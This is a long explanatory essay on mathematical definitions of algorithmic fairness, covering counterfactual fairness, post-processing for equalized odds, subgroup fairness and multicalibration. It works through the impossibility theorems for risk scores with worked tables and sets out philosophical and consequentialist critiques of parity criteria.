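Predictive parity, the property Northpointe defended, applies an idea similar to calibration to decisions. A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity, because the approved applicants in one group may score far above the threshold while those in another barely pass it.

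All five definitions rely on statistics about groups, outcomes, and scores or decisions. Hardt and colleagues proved that two cases can have the same statistics of this kind and still differ in a morally important way. In their first case, the score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which reveals the person's group but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. In the second, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. The first case looks much more like discrimination, but scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both, so no test that uses only these three can tell the cases apart.

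Telling such cases apart requires a claim about causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If *Ŷ*(B) is the decision a person would receive as a member of group B, the condition for someone in group A with features *x* is

P(*Ŷ*(A) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ*(B) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) for every possible decision *y*.

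The moral idea is that traits people do not choose, such as race, should not cause the decision. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, prefer them. Members of one racial group also drive red cars more often but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To check a driver's price, one first estimates the driver's aggressiveness from their race and car. One then changes the driver's race in the causal model, which may change the car's colour but not the driver's aggressiveness, and recalculates the price. A price that depends on colour alone fails this check because it ignores race. If the relationships are linear, a price that uses both colour and race passes, because knowing race allows the insurer to separate aggressiveness from taste in cars.

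Counterfactual fairness can also rule out a perfect predictor. Suppose prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and some of those members default on loans as a result. A bank that correctly predicts who will default satisfies equalized odds, but group membership is still a cause of its refusals. Kusner and colleagues would have the bank rely on factors that group membership does not influence. Identifying these factors requires a causal model, and they acknowledge that specifying one is a strong assumption.

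### Changing the data, the training or the output

Barocas and colleagues compare three points at which engineers can apply a fairness definition. Before training, engineers can transform the data to remove its connection with group membership while keeping as much other information as possible. Any model they train on the new data then satisfies demographic parity, whatever its purpose. They can instead build the fairness condition into training, as the linear program does. This can give the most accurate fair model, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process, and a given method usually works only for certain kinds of model. Finally, they can adjust the output of a trained model. This works even if the model's inner workings are secret, but a common objection is that the adjustment usually treats groups explicitly differently.

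Hardt and colleagues adjust the output. In the earlier example of a hundred loan applicants, the bank approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. It can achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose it lowers the threshold for group B until it approves nine more people, of whom four would repay and five would default. It now approves 16 of the 20 people in group B who would repay, or 80%. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the change costs the bank the profit on one loan.

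The false positive rates are still unequal, at 30% in group A and 27% in group B. There may be no pair of useful thresholds that equalizes both rates, so Hardt and colleagues also let the bank randomize some decisions. The bank could start from its original decisions and change them as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original approvals | 24 would repay, 6 would default | 12 would repay, 3 would default |
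| Adjustment | Approve each of these 30 people with a probability of 5/6 | Approve all 15, and each of the 35 others with a probability of 1/6 |
| Average approvals afterwards | 20 would repay, 5 would default | 13.3 would repay, 7.5 would default |
| True positive rate | 67% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |

The computer finds these fractions by solving another linear program. Its four unknowns are, for each group, the probability of approving someone the bank originally approved and the probability of approving someone it originally refused. The calculation needs only the counts in the original table, not the applicants' files or a new model.

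The adjusted rule meets equalized odds exactly, but it lowers the bank's expected profit from 27 loans' worth to about 21. Four people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans by lottery. The rule also no longer satisfies predictive parity, because 80% of approved applicants now repay in group A and 64% in group B. A bank that has the full scores can usually do better by setting two thresholds per group and holding the lottery only among people who score between them.

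Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They modelled a lender that profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and compared its profit under different rules with the most it could earn by setting each group's threshold freely.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
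| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely than white or Asian people who would not default to qualify. Equal opportunity removed this gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds cost more because the lender had to be as inaccurate for every group as it was for the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues consider this a useful incentive, since the lender can pay for better data and the applicants cannot. The percentages are not forecasts for a real lender, because the researchers made the differences easier to see by counting a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on a new loan.

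### What a precise definition makes possible

The definitions could be useful even if no bank ever adopted such a rule. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues reject the idea that technology alone can solve injustice, but argue that computing can support broader reform. They regard formal definitions of fairness as "diagnostics first and foremost". Hardt and colleagues similarly recommended their own definitions for "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

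Formal work exposes choices that vague language hides. An employer can promise to hire the "most qualified applicant" without saying what that means, but a program that ranks applicants needs a definition of good performance. Abebe and colleagues give the example of scores that courts use before trial. The legal concern is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but some scores predict whether the defendant will miss an appointment, which people often do because they lack transport or have confused the date. Critics can object to this target because it is explicit.

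A goal that everyone shares can still be defined in more than one way. Suppose an agency wants to protect families from financial ruin but has only one subsidy to give. The subsidy would lower the risk of ruin from 90% to 85% for one family and from 40% to 10% for another. The agency should help the second family if it wants the fewest families ruined, but the first if it wants to protect the family at greatest risk. Abebe and colleagues report that in some cases these two objectives rank households in exactly the opposite order.

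Outsiders can also check a precise condition without the organization's cooperation. To test the definitions based on group statistics, they need only people's groups, outcomes, and scores or decisions, so ProPublica could investigate COMPAS without its formula. Some tests require even less. In a 2015 study described in de Raaij's lecture notes, Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta created Google profiles that differed in gender, had them visit job sites and recorded the advertisements shown. An advertisement for jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,816 times to the male profiles and 311 times to the female ones.

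A shared measure also makes methods comparable. Hardt and colleagues could work out how much several ideas of fairness would each cost a lender because they had stated each idea as a constraint on the same lender. Causal definitions allow a different kind of comparison. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal model makes explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness, so two people who disagree about a decision can find out whether they disagree about values or about how the world works.

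Formal work can also show that a proposed technical solution will fail, a role Abebe and colleagues call rebuttal. The American immigration agency ICE once planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing researchers told the agency that no computational method could reliably assess such traits, and it later abandoned the plan. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of algorithms, as the 2016 theorems about risk scores did.

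Abebe and colleagues also describe how these benefits can fail or backfire. People who hear that a surveillance tool is inaccurate may decide to improve it when they should be asking whether to use it at all. A diagnostic measure can also become a target. For example, American regulators see strong evidence of discrimination when an employer selects one group at less than four fifths of another group's rate. This ratio began as a guideline for spotting possible problems, but some employers now enforce it strictly and overlook other kinds of bias. Formalization also doesn't guarantee an open debate, since a company can make all the choices in private and base them on the cheapest data.

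### If nobody can supply the distance

The best-known objection to individual fairness is that it assumes an answer to the question it should settle. According to *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review from a 2018 workshop of about 50 experts, defining the distance between individuals itself seems to require solving a hard problem in fairness. Dwork and colleagues had called justifying this distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) wrote that the need for such a distance had prevented anyone from using the definition in practice.

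Some researchers responded by trying to learn the distance from human judgments. Ilvento proposed asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions about a sample of people, then extending the answers to people outside the sample. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can rarely say how similar two people are but can more easily say which pairs are equally deserving, so it uses those simpler judgments. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019) tested several learning algorithms on people's judgments about who would reoffend. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes other methods that need only someone who can recognize a violation.

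All of these methods reduce the work of specifying a distance, but someone must still choose the judges. Ilvento assumes an arbiter who has no explicit biases and knows the subject well, and such a person may be hard to find or agree on. According to the 2018 workshop's review, people's answers may also not be consistent with any distance.

Another response is to keep the group definitions, which need no distance, and apply them to many more groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, and a rule that approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women. Their alternative, subgroup fairness, limits the following quantity for every subgroup *g* in a large collection:

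P(*g*) × |P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *g*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1)| ≤ γ.

Here P(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population, so a gap of a given size counts for more in a larger subgroup, and γ is the largest violation allowed. A similar condition applies to false positive rates. The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect rule is unfair to the set of people it misjudges. It contains only subgroups that a simple formula can pick out, such as those defined by combinations of protected traits.

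With 18 yes-or-no traits, there are 262,144 possible subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a fairness violation among so many is computationally hard in the worst case, but that ordinary machine learning methods can often do it in practice. Their training algorithm works like a game in which a Learner proposes a rule, an Auditor finds the subgroup with the worst violation, and the Learner revises the rule. On a real dataset with 18 protected attributes, the algorithm roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and still made useful predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later tests, common fairness methods often satisfied their constraints for single traits but violated them for combinations of traits.

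Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did something similar for calibration. A bank that gave all fifty people in group B a score of 40% would be calibrated for the group, because 40% of its members would repay. But it would have made no effort to find out which ones. Multicalibration therefore requires that, for every subgroup *S* in a large collection and every score *v*,

|P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *v*, *S*) − *v*| ≤ α,

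where α is a small error and the condition may fail for a small fraction of people. If a simple computation can identify reliable borrowers in group B, for example from their jobs and payment records, the bank can no longer give them the group's average score. The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score for which predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them and repeats until it finds no more. It learns from past outcomes and can correct any existing model without making it less accurate overall. However, it addresses only the unfairness that arises when a model learns from data, not biases in the data.

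Subgroup fairness and multicalibration reduce the role of contested judgment but do not remove it. According to the workshop's review, someone still has to decide which traits define the subgroups, and whether to include a trait like clothing style, which is innocuous alone but may matter in combination with race. Supporters of formal definitions can reply that a published list of traits may be easier to argue about than fairness in general.

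There is still no consensus on a definition of fairness. In the lecture notes, de Raaij contrasts fairness with differential privacy, a widely accepted standard that limits what the answers to database queries can reveal about any one person. Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition, with databases in place of people. The distance between two databases depends on how many entries differ, which anyone can count, but people disagree about which loan applicants are alike. This may be why the same mathematics led to an accepted standard for privacy but not for fairness. This view suggests writing other social goals as conditions that outsiders can test, and stating the disputed parts openly enough for people to challenge and revise them.

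## The view that the impossibility theorems force an open choice

A court or bank that accepts the case for precise definitions of fairness still has to pick one. It may have good reasons to want several, but the impossibility theorems of 2016 limit which ones it can satisfy together. Researchers who stress these theorems conclude that anyone who acts on predictions about people is choosing between ideas of fairness, knowingly or not, and should choose openly.

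### Why equally reliable flags produce unequal errors

Suppose a court flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. For any group of defendants, let *p* be the base rate, FNR (the false negative rate) the share of reoffenders the court fails to flag, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* relates these three numbers to the false positive rate, FPR, in a single equation that can be derived just by counting people.

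In a group of *N* people, *Np* would reoffend. The court flags all of them except a share FNR, so it makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct flags. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who would not reoffend gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rate then depends only on *p*/(1 − *p*), which is larger in the group with the higher base rate. The rates can match only if the base rates are equal or if PPV is 1, which means that the court never flags anyone wrongly. (A court that flags nobody also avoids the problem, but it has no use for a score.)

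The table works this out for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would reoffend, court flags | 400 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend, court flags | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

In the equation, group C's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and group D's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The court's flags are equally reliable for both groups and catch the same share of reoffenders. Yet the court flags one in five of the people in group C who would not have reoffended, and one in twenty of those in group D. Base rates also differed in the COMPAS data, so some gap of this kind was unavoidable at any cutoff where the score had predictive parity.

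Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects sentences. If flagged defendants get three years and the others get one, the average sentences of people in the two groups who would not reoffend differ by the two extra years times the difference in false positive rates. Here that is 2 × 0.15 years, or between three and four months.

The court can close the gap only by opening another. In each row below, two of the three quantities are equal across groups, and the figure for group C comes first.

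| Equal in both groups | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Both error rates | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

The court could produce the middle row by keeping only a random quarter of its flags in group C. It would then miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders, up from 100. In the bottom row, the court wrongly flags 160 people in group D, up from 40, and nobody in group C benefits. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the researchers behind the 2016 theorems, reports a similar finding by Pleiss and colleagues about measures that are compatible in theory. Satisfying them together in practice meant making predictions worse for one group without improving outcomes for any other.

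### The same conflict for scores

Many courts receive a score and decide for themselves what to do with it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that moving from flags to scores does not help. They asked for three things from a score between 0 and 1:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, of the people with score *v*, a share *v* have the outcome.
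- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. In a group with base rate *p*, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The group's average score is then *x*(1 − *p*) + *yp*.

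Calibration fixes what this average must be. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score. The scores of the whole group therefore add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, and the average score is *p*. So

*p* = *x*(1 − *p*) + *yp*.

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. For base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation becomes *x* + *y* = 1 for one group and 4*x* + *y* = 1 for the other. Subtracting leaves 3*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Any other pair of different base rates gives the same answer, since the equation describes a different line for each base rate and all these lines cross at that point. An average of 0 among people without the outcome means that each of them scores 0, and likewise everyone with the outcome scores 1, so the predictor must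 be perfect.

An ordinary calibrated score can be far from balanced. Suppose half of group C scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while an eighth of group D scores 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Because the score is calibrated, the base rates are 50% and 20%. People who will reoffend have an average score of 0.82 in group C and 0.55 in group D, and people who will not reoffend average 0.18 and 0.11, respectively.

If the base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold. This happens, for example, when everyone gets the same score, although such a score is not very informative. Outside the two special cases, the three conditions cannot all hold. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed nothing about how the data arose, and they let the decision maker know the true risk for every combination of recorded features. More data of the same kind or a better program would therefore not help. Replacing the program with a judge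 would not help either, because the proof applies to anyone who assigns risks.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, while demographic parity requires the averages to be the same. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a related result by Zhao and Gordon. If a yes-or-no rule satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates, counting all mistakes, must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A rule that assigns yes to a share *q* of a group in which a share *p* has the outcome must be wrong about at least the difference between *q* and *p*. Demographic parity requires the same *q* for both groups, and no single *q* is close to base rates of both 50% and 20%. Conflicts also arise outside prediction. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics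 in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several measures of whether scarce resources benefit all groups equally are incompatible.

### What the records cannot settle

Both proofs start from recorded outcomes, such as arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime. A person's view of which criterion is right may well depend on how much they trust the records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical result in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*.

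They separate three spaces that people often conflate. The construct space contains the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as an applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The observed space contains measurable stand-ins, such as an IQ score or a questionnaire. The decision space contains what people receive. In their terms, a procedure is fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. It is non-discriminatory if it does not distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them when it maps the construct space to the decision space.

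Nobody can observe the construct space, so any guarantee needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- **"What you see is what you get."** The distances between people in the records are nearly the same as the real distances between them.
- **"We're all equal."** The groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, whatever the records show.

Assuming the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly guarantees fairness, because the small distortions in the records and in the decision rule can only add up to another small distortion. Assuming the groups are equal, giving each group nearly the same distribution of decisions guarantees non-discrimination. But equalizing decisions across groups is unfair to individuals if the records are accurate, and treating people according to their records discriminates if the records are skewed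 against a group.

Suppose a college's applicants average 70 on an admission test in one group and 60 in another. The test may be accurate, or the groups may be equally able and the test understates one group's ability by ten points. The scores are the same either way, so the college cannot determine from them alone whether to use one cutoff or to admit the same share of each group.

Outside evidence can help somewhat. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, worked differently for Black students. But such a study must compare the questions with some other measure of ability, which may also work differently for different groups. The difficulty is built into the definitions. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes in a critique of the model that structural bias and non-discrimination are both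 comparisons with an unknowable space.

The two assumptions are also extremes. Friedler and colleagues allow that biased measurement may widen a gap that is partly real. Neither guarantee applies in that case, which may be the most common one.

"We're all equal" can be a moral position rather than a belief about facts. Someone may accept that one group is currently less prepared for college, blame the schools its members had to attend, and think the college should disregard the difference. Friedler and colleagues treat the moral and factual versions as the same assumption because the mathematics is identical. They borrow from the economist John Roemer the idea that people who disagree here often disagree about timing. Their dispute, which no measurement could settle, is over the age until which society should level the playing field and after which it may hold people to their own choices.

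### What is left for people to decide

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend any of their three conditions. They wrote that their aim was to establish trade-offs that hold in every setting. Friedler and colleagues wanted later work to state its assumptions about the world. They found that most published methods relied on one of two assumptions without mentioning it. Methods for individual fairness depend on the records being accurate, unless someone supplies the true distance between people, and methods that aim at demographic parity depend on the groups being equal.

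The main lesson that holders of this view draw is that someone must choose between the criteria, and that mathematics can define this choice exactly but cannot settle it. Before 2016, a court could promise a score that was equally reliable for everyone and equally unlikely to harm innocent people of every race. Now, when base rates differ, the court has to say which promise it will break, and a table like the one for groups C and D shows how many people each option would harm.

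The theorems also make fairness measures harder to use as diagnostics. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* considers a standard set of tests to run on any system, like those IBM, Microsoft and Google have published. If the set covers both calibration and error rates, practically every system will fail at least one test. A failed test is informative only if people have decided beforehand which failures matter in that setting.

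The theorems support the political recommendation that the choice between fairness criteria be made openly, but they do not imply it. Northpointe made its choice when it designed COMPAS, and the public learned of it only after journalists obtained the scores.

The theorems also leave open where each criterion applies. The survey describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which a program gives calibrated scores, a person turns them into decisions by applying a threshold, and the decisions have equal error rates. This is consistent with the theorems because calibration holds for the scores and equal error rates hold for the decisions. But the person must apply the threshold mechanically, which few judges would accept. In other designs, the program passes some cases to a human and decides only a subset in which the groups have equal base rates. The program can then meet all the criteria, but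 the program and the human together still make predictions about everyone, so the criteria still conflict for the process as a whole.

A society can also try to change the base rates, or stop making the prediction. According to the survey, many scholars see the theorems as a reason to take this approach and change what a system is for.

### How much the theorems rule out in practice

All of this assumes that people want exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object in *The Possibility of Fairness* that they rarely do. In practice a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points may be acceptable, and allowing a small margin makes many of the combinations that the theorems rule out possible.

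For example, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, their false positive rates are 20% and 13%. If PPV is instead 82% in the first group and 78% in the second, and FNR is 22% and 18%, the false positive rates become 17% and 15%, and no gap is larger than four points. The unavoidable difference remains, but it is spread over three quantities. The same adjustment does little for groups C and D, whose base rates are 30 points apart. Their false positive rates would still be 17% and 6%.

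Bell and colleagues derived a general formula for a version of the problem with overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, in place of PPV. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by the gap in base rates times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates, which is often a small number. Let *ε* be the gap in base rates and *γ* the largest difference anyone will accept in any of the three quantities. For *γ* up to half of *ε*, the share of all combinations of error rates that are feasible is

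4*γ*/*ε* − 4*γ*²/*ε*².

With a 20-point gap, 19% of the combinations are feasible at a margin of one point, 75% at five points, and all of them at ten.

The version with PPV has no such simple formula, so they had a computer count solutions on a grid. It found 3,640 with no margin, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a ten-point margin. The totals depend on how fine the grid is, but the increase is large. At a margin of five points, solutions existed for base-rate gaps of up to ten points and sometimes twenty. Bell and colleagues say that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common, and cite American high school graduation, where the gap between white students and Black and Brown students is about ten points.

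They then took 16 outcomes to predict from five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and an American population survey, and paired them with traits such as sex and race, which gave 32 combinations. For each combination, a computer searched for a set of people to select, as a school might select pupils for tutoring, such that PPV and both error rates were nearly equal across groups. Up to 70% of the selections could be correct. The computer found a solution for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations.

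The size of the gap between groups was only one factor. Racial groups in the survey differed by almost 21 points in how often people had long journeys to work, yet solutions existed when the program selected anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. Urban and rural students differed by 18 points in how often they passed a German exam, and there was no solution. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the base rates, which were near 50% for the journeys and around 11% for the exam. More accurate predictions also allowed more solutions. So did selecting fewer people, because a program that selects only the clearest cases makes fewer mistakes.

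These results weaken the common claim that the criteria can never be met together, but they prove less than the title suggests. The computer had everyone's outcome when it made its selection, so the results show only that a fair selection existed. They don't show that any model could find it from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave that as the next problem and mention one algorithm that attempts it. They also cite work on real models that points the same way. In a study of four public-policy problems by Rodolfa and colleagues, equalizing false negative rates barely reduced precision.

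Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that if all three of their conditions hold approximately, then prediction must be approximately perfect or the base rates approximately equal. This is consistent with what Bell and colleagues found, because the proof shows only that as the allowed error in the conditions approaches zero, prediction must approach perfection or the base rates must approach equality. It doesn't establish how large a difference in base rates is possible with a five-point margin.

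Approximation makes the choice less painful, often much less, but someone still has to set the margin, and that is a moral decision. A five-point margin allows false positive rates of 5% in one group and 10% in another, so people in the second group who would not reoffend are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. For every million such people, five points means 50,000 more wrong decisions. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the margin in advance with the people affected. They also prove that dividing people by several traits at once, such as race and sex, can widen the largest gap in base rates but never narrow it, so the room for approximate solutions tends to shrink as the groups become more specific.

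### Keeping measures that conflict

Dai and Xiao go further and argue that the conflict between measures of fairness is worth preserving. They give three reasons not to follow the usual practice of picking the best measure and dropping the others.

Dai and Xiao's first reason is moral. They follow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic human values can be incompatible without any of them being mistaken. On this account, each measure expresses what some people mean by fairness, so a designer who optimizes PPV and the false negative rate leaves out people who care about false positives. The second reason concerns knowledge. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games have no single feature in common, and Dai and Xiao think "fair" is the same kind of word. One formula captures part of its meaning, much as an IQ test captures part of what people mean by intelligence.

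Their third reason is practical. A model trained to improve a single number tends to rely on quirks of its training data that raise the number and nothing else. Several conflicting targets make this harder, because a shortcut that helps with one usually hurts another. In one experiment they cite, a program learned to label the objects in photographs of rooms and estimate their distance. A training method designed to handle conflicts between the two tasks improved its results on both.

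That evidence comes from image recognition, and it is a guess whether conflicting fairness measures would have the same benefit. Another difficulty is that training a model on several targets usually means minimizing a weighted sum of losses, *λ*₁*L*₁ + *λ*₂*L*₂ + …, where each *L* measures failure on one target and each *λ* is its weight. Whoever sets the weights decides how much of one kind of fairness to give up for another, so keeping every measure can hide this choice in a list of weights. Dai and Xiao's practical proposals partly address this by asking developers to publish how much inconsistency they will tolerate, record the moral reasoning behind each measure, and display all the results side by side.

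### Whether every criterion is a requirement of fairness

The case for keeping every measure depends on each one expressing a defensible idea of fairness, and so does the claim that the theorems reveal a moral dilemma. If one of two incompatible criteria has nothing to do with fairness, it can be given up without losing any fairness.

The philosopher Robert Long makes this argument about false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* (2020). He imagines the organizers of a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. They know people's stride lengths but not their heights, and men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. They exclude everyone with a stride above a certain length. Since men are taller on average, the false positive rate is higher for men. In Long's figures, 100 women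 and 80 men are short enough for the trip, and the organizers wrongly exclude 20 of these women and 40 of these men.

The rates are 20% and 50%, but it is hard to see what the organizers have done wrong. To equalize the rates, they would have to turn away some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long argues more generally that any procedure based on predictions exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and that a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding one, which the decision maker does by setting the right threshold. Once the threshold is right, fairness requires calibration, and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient.

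Long also imagines an agency that uses the score to decide who receives money instead of who goes to jail. If it paid people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require it to set a much higher threshold for Black people than for white people. Few of those who wanted equal false positive rates for COMPAS would want that. Long thinks attention to these rates distracts from what may be wrong with COMPAS, including its use of rearrest as a proxy for crime, and he does not conclude that COMPAS was fair.

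Hedden (2021) extends this criticism in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that of eleven statistical criteria, none except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. He describes a plainly fair algorithm that is as accurate as possible, and shows that it violates the other ten. In his example, each person in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and the algorithm predicts heads if the chance is above half. The rooms might look like this.

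| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Expected heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm bases each prediction on the person's own coin, regardless of their room. No algorithm could do better, and nobody has an obvious complaint. Yet it violates demographic parity, predictive parity and equality of both error rates, even though the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. It violates these criteria because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict.

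In one reply, *People are not coins* argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarized by co-author Hertweck, 2023). Comparing coins with loan applicants suggests why this might matter. A coin's label is complete and correct, and nobody is to blame if the coin is hard to predict. But a bank may find one group harder to predict because it never collected the information that would distinguish the group's members. The false positive and false negative rates can then point to a wrong that calibration would miss. Hedden's claim is also only about predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

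*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that predictive parity is the wrong kind of measure for fairness, because it concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how people act. Hellman thinks the ratio of false positives to false negatives is more revealing. If that ratio is high in one group and low in another, someone may be treating mistakes against one group as more tolerable. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half of it for white defendants.

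Long could answer that a single threshold produces such a pattern whenever base rates differ, as it does on the caving trip. That would not refute Hellman's claim, because she says only that unequal ratios give a reason to suspect unfairness, not that they are unfair in themselves. Hedden also allows that violating one of the criteria he rejects may be some evidence of bias. All three therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They would let an auditor calculate error rates, but not declare a system unfair on that basis alone.

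Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that explains why the answer might vary from case to case. They propose that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects because of a morally arbitrary trait. The principle can therefore support equal error rates for loans and demographic parity for a benefit that everyone has an equal claim to. Before anyone can apply a formula, they have to answer the moral question of which features justify inequality.

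If Long and Hedden are right, the theorems pose less of a dilemma than many computer scientists supposed, and unequal error rates don't by themselves make a court's calibrated score unfair. The court would still have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone, and whether rearrest is a good enough record of crime. Long and Hedden also reached their conclusion by moral argument about caves and coins rather than by calculation, and the defenders of open choice had said that moral argument would have to settle the matter. People who formalize another social goal should therefore expect some of its plausible measures to conflict, and should argue in public about which ones matter and how closely to meet them before anyone builds a system around one.

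## The view that decisions should be judged by their consequences

Long's caving example suggests that a fair decision depends mainly on setting the right threshold. Several statisticians, computer scientists and economists have worked out what that would involve. They use as much mathematics as the researchers they criticize, but they reject parity between groups as the goal. They think designers should choose the decision rule with the best effects on people's lives, even if its error rates differ between groups.

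### One threshold for everyone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) set out the argument as it applies to courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let *r* be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, *b* the value of preventing such a crime, and *c* the expense and harm of detaining someone, including the harm to that person. Detention is worthwhile on average if *rb* is greater than *c*, that is, if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If a society would accept four detentions to prevent one more violent crime, the threshold for *r* is 25%.

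If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best threshold is also the same for everyone. A single threshold also treats equally risky people alike, which Corbett-Davies and Goel find more convincing as a definition of fairness than equal error rates. The two definitions usually conflict, as an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows.

| Risk of a violent crime if released | Group E | Group F |
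|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 760 |
| 20% | 250 | 100 |
| 30% | 250 | 70 |
| 40% | 250 | 70 |
| **Expected offenders if the court releases everyone** | 250 | 145 |

The next table compares using a single threshold with equalizing the false positive rates at the smallest loss of net benefit. The last column shows the net benefit, counting each prevented crime as worth four detentions and subtracting the number of people detained.

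| Rule | Group | Detained | Crimes prevented | False positive rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 25% | E | 500 | 175 | 43% | 200 |
| | F | 140 | 49 | 11% | 56 |
| Equal false positive rates | E | 250 | 100 | 20% | 150 |
| | F | 240 | 69 | 20% | 36 |

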